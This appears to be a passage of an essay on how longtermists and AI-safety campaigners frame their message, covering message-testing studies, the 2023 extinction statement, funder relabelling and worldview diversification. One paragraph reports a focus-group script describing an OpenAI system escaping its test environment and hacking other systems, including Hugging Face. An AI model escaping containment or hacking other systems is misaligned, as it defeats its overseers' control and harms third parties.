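Ord and Thornley came closer to agreeing on what to say in public. Ord thinks that cost-benefit analysis bores or repels many voters, while concern for future generations can move them. Thornley explained that the cost-benefit test is for deciding which projects governments fund, and that advocates may use longtermist arguments to win support for them. A finance ministry could therefore set the budget by cost-benefit analysis, and the minister could defend it by appealing to concern for future generations.

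Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to commit, in private as well as in public, never to press governments for more than cost-benefit analysis and citizens' altruism would support. Otherwise people may fear that longtermists in power would sacrifice the present generation, and may exclude them from politics altogether. A loose movement cannot easily enforce such a promise on its members, so Shulman and Thornley also suggest writing the test into statutes and executive orders. Statutes would be safer because a new president can quickly reverse an order, as happened with the guidance on discount rates in 2025.

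### "You and everyone you know"

Campaigners have more freedom than governments to choose their arguments. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander advises them to begin with the danger to their listeners. He cites a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On that forecast, he writes, AI might kill "you and everyone you know" if you are under about 50. A campaigner who starts with people in the year 30,000 has to win a philosophical argument before getting to the danger.

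Alexander sees two further advantages. Critics would find it harder to accuse the campaigner of neglecting people who are suffering now, and the discussion turns to whether the danger is real, which he thinks is the most important question to settle.

MacAskill replied that people should promote their goals rather than the means they currently favour, because the best means can change. Someone persuaded to eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which could be worse for animals. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s left their movement hostile to a clean source of energy. If AI progress slowed for ten years, people who had joined only because they feared for their lives might leave, while longtermists would move on to the next most useful work.

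How much MacAskill's objection matters depends on what the campaigner wants. Someone recruiting people for whole careers needs them to stay when the evidence changes, but someone campaigning for one safety law needs support only until the law has passed and is no longer at risk of repeal.

The forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Alexander's approach could be dishonest. He doubted that concern for people alive now is usually enough to make existential risk the top priority, so a longtermist who mentions only the danger to the listener may be hiding the premise her own conclusion depends on. Lifland thought this mattered most when recruiting people to work on the risk, and was less sure about donors and policymakers. Alexander replied that his own longtermism amounted to thinking that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with billions of deaths. Lifland said the pitch would be more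 honest if it included that.

A campaigner can answer most of this objection without explaining population ethics. "This could kill us, and it would also end everything humanity might become" gives both reasons briefly. One commenter on Lifland's post suggested opening with the near-term danger and mentioning future generations a few steps later. The objection also doesn't apply to campaigners who would support the work for the sake of people alive today. One participant in a later forum discussion, for example, worked on technical AI safety and was not a longtermist.

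### What message tests have found

Alexander and MacAskill were partly guessing about how audiences would react. MacAskill cited early tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which messages about longtermism and existential risk did about equally well. The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". Commenters pointed out that two of the three best messages he quoted were mostly about risk.

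Rethink Priorities later tested the labels directly. *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024) reports three pilot studies:

- About 1,400 American adults rated causes described in a milder or a more controversial way. The milder description of AI work spoke of making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the other mentioned human extinction. People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but the size of the difference varied greatly between causes.
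- About 2,100 American adults rated nine ideas. A third of them saw only the names, a third only the descriptions and a third both. Longtermism did poorly in all three groups, and more people chose it as their least favourite than any other idea. Global catastrophic risk reduction did fairly well in all three.
- About 1,200 British adults rated general ideas and specific causes. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction came top and longtermism came last. The researchers estimated that about 70% of people would prefer even the next-lowest idea to longtermism.

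These results are a good reason to avoid the word "longtermism" on a leaflet, but they are weaker evidence about the idea's appeal. The American description of longtermism was abstract and referred to effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of catastrophic risk named pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. A concrete description of longtermism might have done better. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions until larger studies have tested more wordings.

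The tests also suggest that campaigners should distrust their instincts. Traders on the prediction site Manifold forecast six of the comparisons and got four wrong. For example, they wrongly expected the British public to prefer "effective giving" to "AI safety".

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to find out which themes could mobilise the public. Risks to jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

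Trippenbach and colleagues consider a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed opinions about nuclear war. They answer that viewers had already seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. On this explanation, a message about catastrophe can persuade people who have seen something like it.

The polling firm Engagious reported evidence for that in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In July, the script supported its warning about catastrophe by citing Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script described how OpenAI's system had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI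 company Hugging Face. Participants then stopped treating future dangers as scaremongering, and many were horrified.

This was not a controlled experiment. Engagious gives no sample sizes, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Still, the result fits Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation.

Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners can therefore talk about familiar harms while asking for measures that also reduce the risk of an AI takeover. This matters because campaigning about jobs may otherwise lead only to laws about jobs, which would do little to prevent a takeover.

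Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which promised rapid gains in health, longevity and food production, but participants did not believe many of these claims. If the wider public is equally sceptical, MacAskill's warning about creating "AI-accelerationists" applies more to technologists and investors than to voters.

### The extinction statement of 2023

The best-known public appeal on AI risk makes neither case. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement gives no reason why extinction would be bad, people can sign it whether they are longtermists concerned about future generations or simply don't want their families to die.

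The statement is easier to agree with because of what it leaves out, but it gives no guidance on which dangers matter apart from extinction or how much to spend. In a Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. Another 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and about 9% thought that people would keep AI under control. These disagreements are mostly about urgency and probability, and an argument about the value of future generations would not settle them.

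Agreement did not lead to a mass movement either. Trippenbach and colleagues report that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the statement.

### New labels at the funders

Several organisations moved away from the word "longtermism" in 2023. Barnes (2023) noted the trend in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), and people involved gave some of the reasons in their replies.

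| Organisation | Earlier label | Later label | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) team | GCR Capacity Building team | The new term better describes what people in this field work on |
| Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge donations | "Creating a better future" | "Reducing global catastrophic risks" | Donors with different values can support the same work |
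| Longview Philanthropy | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | None in the discussion |

Barnes guessed that the motive was almost entirely public relations. A researcher at Giving What We Can denied that this was true of the organisation, and said that its new category could still include projects that make sense only to a longtermist. Giving What We Can therefore uses "global catastrophic risk" in the plural sense, which takes no position on future generations. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy also denied that public relations was her main reason. She had drafted her argument for the change in summer 2022, and her growing belief that advanced AI would arrive soon had strengthened it.

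Barnes had two main worries. The first was that the new label hides the difference between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone, and between an acceptable future and an excellent one. The second was that it may mislead recruits about why the organisation wants them. If the work is worthwhile only on longtermist grounds and longtermism turns out to be false, recruits who have never considered those grounds won't know to leave.

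For each programme, a funder could state whether it would still pay for the work if it considered only people alive now. A label can't convey that much information. With this information, donors could choose for themselves, and the funder could use whichever label the public understands.

In March 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours said it was shifting to focus more on artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The term doesn't specify why the technology matters.

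### Worldview diversification

A funder that is unsure how much the far future matters can divide its budget among the moral outlooks it finds plausible and spend each share as that outlook recommends. Open Philanthropy calls this worldview diversification.

The alternative is to average the outlooks. Suppose a foundation has $100 million, global health saves a life for $5,000, and AI safety saves a present life for $12,500. If future people count fully, even Greaves and MacAskill's smallest population estimate implies that $1 million spent on AI safety saves a million lives. A foundation that simply averages should then give all $100 million to AI safety even if it considers longtermism almost certainly false, as long as it thinks the chance that longtermism is true is more than about one in 8,000.

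A foundation that gives the two outlooks equal shares would spend $50 million on health and $50 million on AI safety. It would save about 14,000 present lives in expectation, compared with 20,000 if it spent everything on health. It would still spend half as much on AI safety as a longtermist would want, and if returns diminish, that half would achieve more than half of the benefit.

The approach has drawbacks. Nobody knows what share each outlook should get, and the result depends on how the funder groups the outlooks. If two versions of longtermism each receive a share, longtermism gets more money without becoming any more plausible. Alexander calls choices like this a "moral parliament" manoeuvre, a compromise between values reached without calculation.

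Barnes adds that diversification is useful only where the outlooks lead to different choices. If a donor thinks the risk from AI is high enough that safety work saves present lives more cheaply than global health work does, both outlooks support funding AI safety. Uncertainty about future people then gives her no reason to split her money between the two causes.

### Longtermism's political critics

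Some critics object to more than the labels. An article in Salon (2022) describes longtermism as an increasingly influential ideology whose supporters depend on marketing and brand management. It notes that effective altruism, the movement longtermism grew out of, first concentrated on global poverty. Later name changes will not have reassured anyone who already saw longtermism this way.

A more serious criticism is that longtermism can excuse neglecting people who need help now. This is a fair objection to moving money from malaria to AI safety solely because of enormous future populations. It is much weaker against a government that pays for AI safety because its own citizens would gain more than they spend. Dropping longtermism would not remove the conflict for donors, since those who count only present people still have to choose between AI safety and malaria.

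Critics also fear that people who believe they are protecting trillions of lives will not accept ordinary limits. A commenter on Alexander's post thought that Émile Torres, one of longtermism's best-known opponents, was basically right about this. They imagined a choice between certain survival on Earth for 5 billion years and a gamble with a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a magnificent future across the reachable universe. A longtermist who only maximises total welfare would take the gamble. On Greaves and MacAskill's population figures, 5 billion years on Earth would contain about 5 × 10^17 lives, while a 1% chance of filling the Milky Way with digital life would yield an expected 10^43 lives.

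Longtermists can avoid this conclusion by limiting the risks and sacrifices that anyone may impose on others. Ord defends such limits, and Shulman and Thornley's proposed commitment would apply them in politics. But the limits need a justification other than the sum of future welfare, so critics are right to ask longtermists to state them openly. People who count only the present generation need such limits too, because in Bostrom's simplest model, which ignores future generations, launching superintelligence is the better choice even at a very high risk of killing everyone.
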